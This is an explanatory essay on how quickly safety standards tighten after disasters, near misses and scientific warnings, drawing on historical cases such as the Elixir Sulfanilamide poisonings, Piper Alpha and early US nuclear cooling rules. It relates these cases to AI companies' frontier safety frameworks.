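# How fast safety standards tighten without a disaster, and what that implies for frontier AI safety frameworks

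## What counts as safety rules tightening without a disaster?

A safety standard is a stated requirement meant to limit harm from a product or activity. Legislatures and regulators write many of them, industry bodies write others, and a company can write its own. An old saying holds that these rules are written in blood, meaning that authorities tighten them only after people die. Daily Kos' *East Palestine Rail Disaster Example of Much Broader Regulatory Failure in US* traces the phrase to the 1901 annual report of Michigan's Commissioner of Railroads.

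People who repeat the saying may mean that a disaster is enough to change the rules, or that rules tighten only after one. The first claim is fairly often wrong. A year after a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and released toxic chemicals into the town, no new safety regulation was in force, although senators from both parties had introduced a bill. The second claim is harder to judge, and it matters to the companies that build the most capable AI models, because several of them publish policies on handling catastrophic risks and plan to improve those policies version by version. If other industries have tightened their rules only after mass casualties, there is little precedent for that plan. If they have often tightened them with less prompting, we should ask how far and how quickly they did so.

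One reason to take the saying seriously is that US regulators must weigh the cost of a new rule against the lives they expect it to save. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, put the allowance at about $6.4 million per life, at a time when no major US airline had had an accident for over a decade. At that rate, a rule costing $640 million must be projected to save 100 lives, and regulators cannot project that many in an industry that is already safe. The foundation reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had barely managed to justify a rule on pilot fatigue. Industry bodies and companies do not have to pass this test when they tighten their own standards.

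### How a standard tightens

A standard tightens when it requires more, covers more or binds more firmly. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency required more by cutting the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre. In 1995 the FAA widened coverage by extending the safety rules for large airlines from scheduled planes with more than 30 passenger seats to those with 10 or more. In 1990 Congress made workplace safety rules bind more firmly by raising the maximum fine for a wilful breach from $10,000 to $70,000, without changing employers' duties.

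One of the three can tighten while another loosens. A regulator can lower a limit and lose its inspectors in the same year, and a company can add a new risk to its policy while weakening its promise to stop work if that risk appears. Whether such a combination counts as tightening is a matter of judgement.

### Five triggers

What sets a change off falls roughly into five classes:

- A disaster is a single, sudden, widely noticed event with serious harm, to which the makers of a new rule openly respond. The attacks of September 11, 2001, after which Congress legislated on airport screening and cockpit security, are a plain case.
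- A near miss exposes a hazard but does little or no harm. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 fits, since it did no visible damage and apparently killed no one.
- Continuing harm means deaths or illness that accumulate steadily, with no single event that stands out. Car crashes kill people a few at a time, in scattered places, and so draw less notice than one air crash.
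- A scientific warning is a finding or test result that shows a hazard before it has done widespread harm. Aircraft engineers knew that fuel vapour in a tank could explode, and early designs of the Boeing 747 included some consideration of a system to prevent it, long before such an explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996.
- Commercial or legal pressure comes from lawsuits, large customers and gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a body that can shut non-compliant products out of a market, such as a regulator, an insurer or a browser maker.

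The TWA case shows that a trigger can be present without any change following. People with a stake in the labels can also dispute them. The political scientist Thomas Birkland recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that supporters of nuclear power presented Three Mile Island to Congress as a success, because the plant's redundant safety systems had worked.

Whether a rule change counts as tightening without a disaster can depend on which disasters are counted. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and the accident reopened arguments about nuclear power in Europe and the United States, though countries drew different conclusions from it. Suppose a European regulator then demanded better flood protection at its own country's reactors, none of which had failed. This would be tightening without a disaster if we counted only national disasters,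 but not if we counted disasters anywhere in the industry. Under the definition above, the change is disaster-driven if the regulator openly cites Fukushima, even though the accident happened in another country.

The influence of older disasters is harder to trace. Birkland notes that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie was still fresh in the minds of American security experts when the 2001 attacks came. An official who tightened baggage screening in the late 1990s might have had Lockerbie in mind and never written it down. Going by what rule-makers cite will miss that kind of influence, and so will probably overstate how much tightening happens without a disaster. The same method can also overstate a disaster's influence. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of September 11, but the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years, and the attacks gave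 their supporters an opening.

### What political scientists expect

The academic version of the saying starts with John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have already worked out, and the political mood. Change becomes possible when someone joins all three, and he called such a moment a policy window.

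A policy window can open when an indicator, such as a death rate, shifts far enough to alarm officials, or when a focusing event forces them to pay attention to a problem. Kingdon thought that indicators are often not enough by themselves and that problems "need a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. He also thought that this push works only if it connects with ideas already in circulation.

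Kingdon's account implies that change comes either in a short burst or after a wait of no fixed length. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a recent review of research in his tradition, still describe the policy window as often fleeting. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes his warning that those who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along." It also illustrates how short a window can be with the example of gun laws in the United States, where support for stricter laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month.

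Birkland narrowed the idea of a focusing event so that researchers could test it. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He looks for its effects over the next two years, though he allows that some fade much sooner and others unfold over a much longer period. An event may also have no effect. He thinks it can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it does not create new policy by itself.

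A quick response also doesn't mean that anyone has worked out what went wrong. Congress passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security before the commission on the September 11 attacks issued its report in 2004. After the school shooting at Columbine in 1999, journalists and members of Congress discussed explanations ranging from guns to video games to lax parenting. The laws that followed dealt mostly with criminal penalties and money for school security, areas where Congress had the power to legislate.

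Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points out that Kingdon's model has trouble explaining why so much policy stays unchanged for decades. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from that stability. A legislature can attend to only a few issues at a time, so it leaves the rest to small communities of specialists. Baumgartner and Jones call such a community a policy monopoly when one interest dominates it and a reassuring public image protects it. The monopoly dampens pressure for change, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature.

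The damping can fail. If the public image sours, outsiders take an interest and attract still more outsiders, and policy may change abruptly. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare this to a sandpile on which grains fall slowly and steadily until, now and then, a single grain sets off a huge slide. They write that an abrupt policy change can follow "a mighty blow" or minor events that add up over time. Their example is US crime policy. In the late 1960s, amid rising crime and urban riots, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all increased together. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

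Baumgartner and Jones therefore predict a long period of very little change, then a jump out of proportion to whatever came just before it. They also expect the jump to last, because the newcomers set up institutions that remain after public attention moves on.

The popular saying is much stronger than the scholarship people might cite for it. None of these writers claims that people must die before safety rules tighten. Kingdon allows that indicators can also prompt change. Baumgartner and Jones allow for an accumulation of small things, and they date the collapse of the US nuclear industry's policy monopoly to 1974, five years before Three Mile Island.

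Birkland concedes that this scholarship has a weakness of its own, because nobody can tell how "focal" an event was until its effects have appeared. Anyone who studies only the events that proved focal will find that change followed them, more or less by definition. This research also began with the US federal government, whose separated powers make any change hard to start. Later researchers have applied it to other governments, but a company revising its own policy faces fewer formal obstacles and may well move in smaller, more frequent steps, which may be just as easy to undo.

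### Measuring how fast a standard moved

The speed of a change is hard to interpret without its size. For a numerical limit, the size is the ratio of the old limit to the new one, so the arsenic rule was a fivefold tightening. Wider coverage can be measured by the number of planes, plants or people added. Firmer enforcement often has to be described in words.

The lag is the time from the trigger to the adoption of the stricter standard. The starting date is obvious when the trigger is a disaster, but it has to be chosen when the trigger is a scientific warning. That choice can greatly change the result, so a figure for the lag means little without its starting point. In 1999 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that the old arsenic limit did not protect health well enough, and the new limit followed two years later. But researchers had linked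 arsenic in drinking water to cancer decades earlier, and measured from then, the lag is decades long. Choosing a starting date is even harder for continuing harm, which has no first day.

Time to compliance is a separate quantity, which measures how long the people under a rule take to meet it after it is adopted. Water suppliers, for example, had until 2006 to reach the arsenic limit that the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2001. After a fatal Amtrak crash in Philadelphia in 2015, the government issued an order very quickly, but the installation of safety equipment was slow. The trade magazine ISHN reported that the Federal Railroad Administration gave Amtrak five days to identify every curve between Boston and Washington where the speed limit dropped by more than 20 miles per hour, and 20 days to submit a plan for them. Meanwhile, 41 railroads already faced a deadline for installing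 automatic braking systems, and only three expected to meet it.

The remaining measure is whether the change lasted. A later government may repeal a rule or grant so many exemptions that the rule has little effect. A voluntary standard can lapse even more quietly.

A change counts as fast if it was adopted within about five years of the trigger. This cutoff is a convention. Birkland's two-year limit suits the study of attention in Congress, but technical rules usually take longer to draft, consult on and defend in court, so a two-year limit would class much quick rule-making as slow.

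### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. In an example from a September 2024 primer by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, a model could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that help. It must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. A company that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it, and may have to pause development as its models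 approach that capability. Because tests can miss capabilities, a company can leave a margin by acting when the capability seems close. By the time of the primer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework, and sixteen companies had said they would set one up.

In an if-then commitment, a company agrees in advance how it will respond to a scientific warning, so that the warning alone should be enough to prompt action. When a model crosses the threshold and the company adds the safeguards it promised, the standard has worked as written but has not tightened. It tightens when the company rewrites it, for instance by lowering a threshold, adding a category of risk or giving itself less room to decide case by case. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left the company that room because it listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards without fixing which safeguards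 went with which capability. The company said it intended to match them in a later version.

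## How fast do rules tighten after a disaster, and how often do they not?

In the best-known cases, a stricter standard followed a serious accident within about four years, and often within one. Other accidents, some of them deadlier, led to no comparable change for a decade or more.

| Event | Stricter standard | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, April 1912 | First SOLAS convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | 21 months |
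| Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, autumn 1937 | US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months |
| Withdrawal of thalidomide in West Germany, November 1961 | US Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 10 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Industry inspection body, December 1979; regulator's action plan, May 1980 | about 9 and 14 months |
| Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, July 1988 | UK offshore safety case regulations, late 1992 | just over 4 years |
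| Explosion of TWA Flight 800, July 1996 | US rule on flammable fuel tanks, July 2008 | 12 years |
| Train collision at Darien, Connecticut, August 1969 | US law requiring automatic train control, October 2008 | 39 years |

Three Mile Island was a near miss, but the industry and its regulator reacted as they might have to a disaster.

### Quick responses and the drafts behind them

In the summer of 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it across the country without a toxicity test, which US law did not require. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

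Selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself illegal. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act about eight months after the first reports of deaths, but the Senate had received the original bill in June 1933. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) cites four sets of congressional hearings on the bill, the last of which ended in August 1935, two years before anyone took the elixir. According to Ballentine, most of the arguments were over by 1937 and the bill had stalled. The FDA already wanted new powers when Franklin Roosevelt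 took office, in areas including cosmetics, medical devices and factory inspections, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history.

The poisonings sped up the bill and also changed it. Congress added a section requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did not, the drug could go on sale. Ryan's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* credits this law with making the agency a gatekeeper. The disaster seems to explain the part of the act that mattered most for drug safety, though it explains little of the rest. Earlier deaths had not been enough to bring about this requirement. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that the drug dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for years, and that another, cinchophen, had caused fatal liver damage.

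Scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, according to Carpenter and Sin. Carpenter and Sin's examples range from the Bhopal gas leak and the birth defects caused by thalidomide to Ralph Nader's report on car safety and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. A book is not a disaster in the sense used here, and birth defects that accumulate over several years are closer to continuing harm. If "crisis" is defined this broadly, nearly every law will count as having followed one.

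The thalidomide case is awkward in other ways too. The drug, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market, so for Americans it was close to a near miss. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly about prices, and his bill was in trouble when the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. The Drug Amendments became law that October. They required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, and they ended the 60-day default, so no new drug could be sold until the FDA approved it. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, so the efficacy requirement would not have kept it off the market, and Kefauver had wanted that requirement before most Americans had heard of the drug.

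The *Titanic* had about 2,200 people on board and lifeboat places for 1,178, which was more than British rules required. The rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, on a scale that stopped at 10,000 tons, less than a quarter of the *Titanic*'s size. The Board of Trade had asked a committee to revise the scale in 1911, but the committee's proposal fell far short of a place for everyone. The disaster led to a much stricter standard in the 1914 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which required a lifeboat place for everyone on board. The convention also required a continuous radio watch on large passenger ships and set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. It was due to take effect in 1915, but war broke out first. Several countries put parts of it into their own law, but no SOLAS convention came fully into force until 1933.

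After Three Mile Island, the utilities that ran American reactors moved faster than their regulator. By December 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, issues report cards and shares good practice. INPO cannot shut a plant down, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a plant must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's insurer, and that the government can still revoke the licence of an operator that ignores its peers.

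The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), stopped granting operating licences after the accident, resumed in February 1980 and published its action plan that May. The accident had begun with a stuck valve and grew worse because the operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, so much of the response dealt with people. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe tougher training, testing and licensing for operators, and at least two resident inspectors at every site. Utilities also had to make plans to evacuate everyone within ten miles of a plant. Some of these changes were under way before the accident. The NRC already had resident inspectors, and a government task force had proposed the ten-mile zone in December 1978.

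The British response to Piper Alpha was slower and more deliberate. The platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people (FABIG, *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*). The government waited for a public inquiry under a judge, Lord Cullen, who reported in November 1990, and it accepted all 106 of his recommendations at once. Two years later it adopted the regulations at the centre of his report. They required the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case, a document showing that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has reduced the risk to people as far as is reasonably practicable. Each safety case needs the regulator's acceptance.

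Cullen had a model to work from. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, traced some of the principles to British rules of 1984 for chemical sites on land, which the government had never applied offshore. Barrell, who ran the new offshore safety division, stressed that the older rules only required a company to supply information, whereas a safety case had to demonstrate that the company's arrangements were adequate. The 1984 rules put into British law a European directive that followed a 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 workers, and a 1976 release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. Britain therefore took ten years after Flixborough to introduce the rules that Cullen built on.

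Enforcement tightened along with the rules. The offshore division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, with a target of 400 by 1994. Operators finished implementing the safety case regime in November 1995, seven years after the explosion. By March 1996, the government had made four sets of offshore safety regulations in response to the Cullen report (Hansard, 1996).

Most of these quick changes depended on work done before the accident, as Kingdon's idea of a policy window would predict. A lag of eight months measures how long Congress took to finish a bill it already had, so it is a poor guide to how long writing one would take. When the main proposal was not ready, as with Piper Alpha, the process took years even though the government was willing and the industry largely cooperative.

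### The same disasters, measured from an earlier start

Similar accidents had often preceded the one that changed the rules. American steamboat boilers had been exploding with heavy loss of life since 1816, but Congress didn't pass its first steamboat safety act until July 1838, 22 years later. The act came ten weeks after the four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing.

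The 1838 act was weak as well as late. It required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and it told owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats without saying how many. Inspectors had to decide for themselves, so standards differed between districts. The explosions continued. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, burned on the Hudson River while racing another boat, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a second act 33 days later. It restricted the materials builders could use in boilers, required a pressure test, licensed pilots and engineers, and specified how many lifeboats and fire extinguishers a passenger boat must carry. Legislators rarely write such detailed rules from scratch in a month, but 14 years of failures under the first act had shown them what was missing.

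Automatic train control, which brakes a train if its driver passes a red signal or goes too fast, took even longer. In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, killing four people. The following year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended automatic control, and it kept recommending it for nearly four decades. By the time the railroads had installed the equipment, the board had counted more than 150 accidents, with about 300 deaths, that automatic control could have prevented.

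Congress finally acted in October 2008, 34 days after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Both chambers had already passed versions of the bill before the crash, so the 34-day gap makes the response look faster than it was. The law gave the railroads until the end of 2015 to comply. Congress later extended the deadline, and the railroads completed the work in December 2020.

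The fuel tank explosion on TWA Flight 800 killed 230 people. Investigators asked for changes to tank design within five months. In 2001 the FAA told manufacturers to find and remove anything in the tanks that might cause a spark. It did not require airlines to make the vapour less flammable, usually by filling the empty space in the tank with nitrogen-enriched air, until 2008. Airlines then had about nine years to refit their existing planes. The 2001 rule came just within the five-year cutoff for a fast change and the 2008 rule came long after it, so whether the response to TWA 800 counts as fast depends on which rule is used.

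Death tolls do little to explain these differences. Three Mile Island apparently killed nobody, and TWA 800 killed more than twice as many people as the elixir. Cost seems to explain more. The 1938 law required companies to test new products, while the rules for trains and fuel tanks required refitting equipment already in service. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that train control would cost roughly twenty times what its safety benefits were worth. An agency that must justify its rules by weighing costs against lives could hardly have required it without an order from Congress. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because safety cases were expensive too and the British government adopted them anyway.

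Many responses fall between the extremes. In March 1975, a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. It burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The NRC began a research programme and issued new fire protection rules in 1980, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Britain took about as long to act after the drilling rig *Sea Gem* collapsed in the North Sea in 1965. The resulting 1971 act put a single manager in charge of safety on each installation, and some of the regulations under it were still in force when Piper Alpha exploded.

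### Starting from the disasters instead of the rules

People remember these cases because a rule eventually followed. To find out how often disasters change rules, a researcher has to start with a set of disasters and check whether rules changed afterward. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) does something close to this for floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in 85 countries.

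The researchers measured policy through the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations programme adopted in 2005. Governments in the programme scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities in areas such as legislation, early-warning systems and emergency plans. The researchers compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015. They then used a database of 10,976 hazard events since 1970 to check whether the events of 2007–2011 had been more frequent, deadlier or costlier than normal for that country. If disasters drive reform, the countries with an unusually bad 2007–2011 should have improved the most.

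Countries that had worse disasters than usual did not raise their scores more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The result changed little when they defined "normal" over 10 years or 40, or when they adjusted for countries' starting scores. Chile and Japan both had severe earthquakes, with economic losses of about 5.5 and 3.4 times their usual level. Chile then raised its score by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain of any country, while Japan's score did not change. The largest gain, 1.55 points, was in Swaziland, where hazards had affected fewer people than usual.

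Nohrstedt and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of the countries raised their scores over the period, and that those with a run of disasters did no better than the others. If the scores are accurate, most governments were tightening their policies anyway. But the gains were small, averaging about 0.2 points, and the governments scored themselves. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that officials had little reason to inflate their scores, since the programme neither rewarded nor punished anyone. That is a fair argument, though officials may still like to report progress.

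Such a broad score can miss large changes. Japan scored zero, even though its earthquake also led to the Fukushima accident, and in 2012 the country set up a new, independent nuclear regulator, which rewrote its safety standards. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt cited Japan's turn away from nuclear power as a change that his study was not designed to detect. The study also covers only national policy. A later study of city governments by Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, found that in countries with more capacity to adapt, cities did more to prepare after costly disasters, especially against the type of disaster they had just been through.

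So the 2021 result is good evidence that unusually heavy exposure to natural hazards does not, on average, advance national policy as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular disaster leaves the relevant rule unchanged.

### Are industrial accidents different?

A reasonable objection is that natural disasters differ from industrial accidents because no manufacturer is responsible for them. After an industrial accident, there is usually a company to blame, a regulator with power over it and a defect that engineers can identify, and only one paragraph of the rules may need to change. To become safer from earthquakes, a country has to change its building codes, land use, hospitals and schools, and thousands of local officials have to cooperate.

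The economic damage from a disaster may also keep governments from tightening rules. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, model a climate disaster that makes voters more worried about the next one but also destroys output and requires spending on rebuilding. If the economic effect is larger, the government does less to prevent future disasters even though the public wants more. They illustrate this with the storms of 1990, when Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more climate-related disasters than usual. Over the next decade, those four countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than twelve other Western European countries did, even though public concern about global warming across the region tended to rise more where the storms did more damage.

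Galanis and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a test, since sixteen countries are too few to settle the matter. It is also odd to expect a government whose coast has just flooded to pass a law cutting emissions, when it might sensibly spend the money on sea walls. But their mechanism suggests that industrial accidents should change rules more easily, because they leave governments less to rebuild. The elixir destroyed no roads or harbours. The British government had no such rebuilding to do after Piper Alpha either, and it planned to raise spending on offshore safety regulation from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

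The objection is persuasive up to a point. A company that can be blamed for a disaster can also lobby against the new rule, and it will know what the rule would cost. The train collisions and TWA 800 both involved identifiable companies, capable investigators and a known technical remedy, yet the decisive rules took decades for the collisions and twelve years for TWA 800.

The same industrial accident can also lead to very different results in different countries. *How Do Countries with Identical Hazards End Up with Different Industrial Safety* (Roullier and Larouzée, 2025) contrasts Germany, which decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima, with countries that relied more heavily on it and gradually improved their existing plants. After the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse exploded in September 2001, France responded quickly, with a July 2003 law requiring special risk-prevention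 plans for the areas around its most dangerous plants. Roullier and Larouzée say that similar events elsewhere have not led to such drastic changes, which they attribute to weaker public pressure or to economic priorities. That explanation is plausible, but they use selected examples and do not count how often each outcome occurs.

The wider literature on crises doesn't supply the count either. In *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) coded 428 articles from two decades of research. They found that scholars still disagree about what a crisis is, and they complain that much of this work assumes crises cause policy change without establishing how. They included only articles that explicitly discussed the link between crisis and change, so we would learn little from even a perfect tally of them about accidents that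 nobody connected with a rule. A researcher who wanted the figure for industry would have to list every accident above some level of harm, including the forgotten ones, and check what happened to the relevant rule over the next five years.

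## Why did US nuclear rules tighten before Three Mile Island?

American regulators had been tightening the rules for nuclear plants for more than a decade before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) notes that many scholars place the industry's turning point in the late 1960s and early 1970s, although people outside the field tend to see the accident as the turning point. By the early 1970s, no reactor accident had harmed the American public. The regulators' own safety advisers started the tightening, small experiments with an alarming result sped it up, and opponents of nuclear power pushed it further through the courts and public hearings.

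Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated nuclear power. Congress had told it to promote the technology as well as protect the public from its hazards. The AEC feared that strict rules would discourage investors. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." A company needed a construction permit to start building a reactor and an operating licence to run it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the applications.

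### Bigger reactors

In the mid-1960s, utilities began ordering reactors far larger than any in service. According to Walker and Wellock, designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts within a few years, but engineers had operating experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

Size mattered because the radioactive material in a reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the remaining heat is at first about 6 or 7% of full power. Water flowing through the core normally carries it away. If a large pipe broke, the water would escape, and unless an emergency system quickly replaced it, the fuel could melt through the reactor's steel vessel.

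The last barrier was the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor. Experts were confident it would hold in a small plant. But larger cores gave off more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor, or cause a steam or chemical explosion that broke the shell.

In November 1965, the advisory committee had already warned the AEC about another kind of accident that had never happened, the bursting of the steel reactor vessel, although it thought this very unlikely. Companies reacted angrily, and one industry representative asked, "where is it going to stop?" (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). In August 1967, 21 months after the warning, the AEC published detailed criteria for making and inspecting the vessels. The criteria were formally only guidelines, but the AEC used them to judge applications,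 and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers eventually adopted several in its own code.

The harder problem of meltdown came up in the summer of 1966, when the committee was reviewing two applications that looked routine. Dresden III in Illinois was a copy of a reactor the AEC had already approved, and Indian Point II in New York would stand on an approved site. Neither manufacturer had a proven way to contain a melted core, so both relied on better emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. The committee accepted this, but it also drafted a letter urging the AEC to develop reactors that could withstand a meltdown even if the emergency cooling failed. The AEC's commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter, because it "might lead to misunderstanding by the public," and proposed a task force instead.

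William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. In their October 1967 report, they concluded that existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough but acknowledged that if those systems failed, the containment might fail too. Walker calls the report a milestone because no official source had publicly admitted this before. The AEC released it with a press notice that gave no hint of its contents.

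Public safety now depended on emergency cooling that nobody had tested at close to full scale. The AEC tightened its requirements one plant at a time. It expected new applicants to match the cooling systems of Dresden III and Indian Point II, and it persuaded the owners of reactors under construction to improve theirs. Some older plants had almost no emergency cooling, but the AEC only advised their owners to study the problem.

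The AEC was also building a reactor in Idaho to test what happens when coolant escapes. But it diverted money from that project to fast breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, and the tests were delayed by years.

### The cooling tests

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Idaho site ran small preliminary experiments with an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape, as it would through a broken pipe, and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure in the vessel blocked this water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

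The tests were weak evidence about real reactors, because the model differed from them in size, layout and plumbing. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations behind the full-size systems. The AEC tried to keep the tests secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing the agency to license plants faster, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor.

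In June 1971 the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling. The main one was that the metal tubes holding the fuel must not exceed 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 Celsius) in an accident. Near that temperature the metal reacts quickly with steam, which makes it brittle and releases more heat. Companies had to show by calculation that their systems would keep the tubes below the limit, and some plants would have to run at lower power to meet it.

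The lag was well under a year if measured from the first of the Idaho experiments, and nearly five years if measured from the advisory committee's draft letter of August 1966. Both would count as fast, though the second only barely.

In the same month the AEC proposed to cut the radioactive releases it allowed from plants by a factor of about 100. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, had estimated that the existing limit would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. Most radiation specialists thought this greatly overstated the danger, and the AEC acted partly to reassure the public. The new limits largely wrote existing practice into the rules, since in 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of what the old rules allowed in liquids and less than 1% in gases.

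### Calvert Cliffs and the cooling hearings

The dispute over emergency cooling continued after the interim criteria were issued. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless," and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts. The AEC agreed to hold one set of public hearings for all reactors, which it preferred to having the same argument at every plant.

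Before the hearings began, the AEC lost an important court case over the National Environmental Policy Act. The act, which Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC read it narrowly, planning to rely on other agencies' assessments and to have its licensing boards consider the environment only if a participant in a case raised the subject.

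Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act." The ruling required the AEC to write its own environmental impact statement for each reactor and to consider environmental effects other than radiation. According to a history of the industry that Benson cites, licensing stopped for a year and a half while the AEC changed its procedures.

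In August the AEC announced that it would accept the ruling rather than appeal. Nixon had just appointed a new chairman, James Schlesinger, who wanted the agency to take environmental concerns more seriously. In October Schlesinger told an industry audience that the AEC would not "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles." The agency had been hiding test results that spring, so the change of leadership probably mattered.

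The cooling hearings opened in early 1972 and lasted 135 days, spread over a year and a half. Participants included the AEC's staff, three states, several utilities, the four main reactor manufacturers and an alliance of sixty campaign groups. Opponents accused the AEC of intimidating engineers who disagreed with it, and the testimony showed that its experts disagreed about the interim criteria.

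At the end of 1973 the AEC adopted final criteria, which lowered the temperature limit from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Walker and Wellock call the revisions small but important. The AEC also applied the criteria to reactors that already had licences, which Benson describes as a rare step for a major new requirement.

Researchers did not run a loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in the larger Idaho reactor until December 1978. The core stayed cooler than they had calculated, so the small experiments had probably made emergency cooling look worse than it was. Because the AEC was acting before a disaster, it had to guess what kind of accident to prevent, and its guess was partly wrong. It concentrated on a break in a large pipe, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve.

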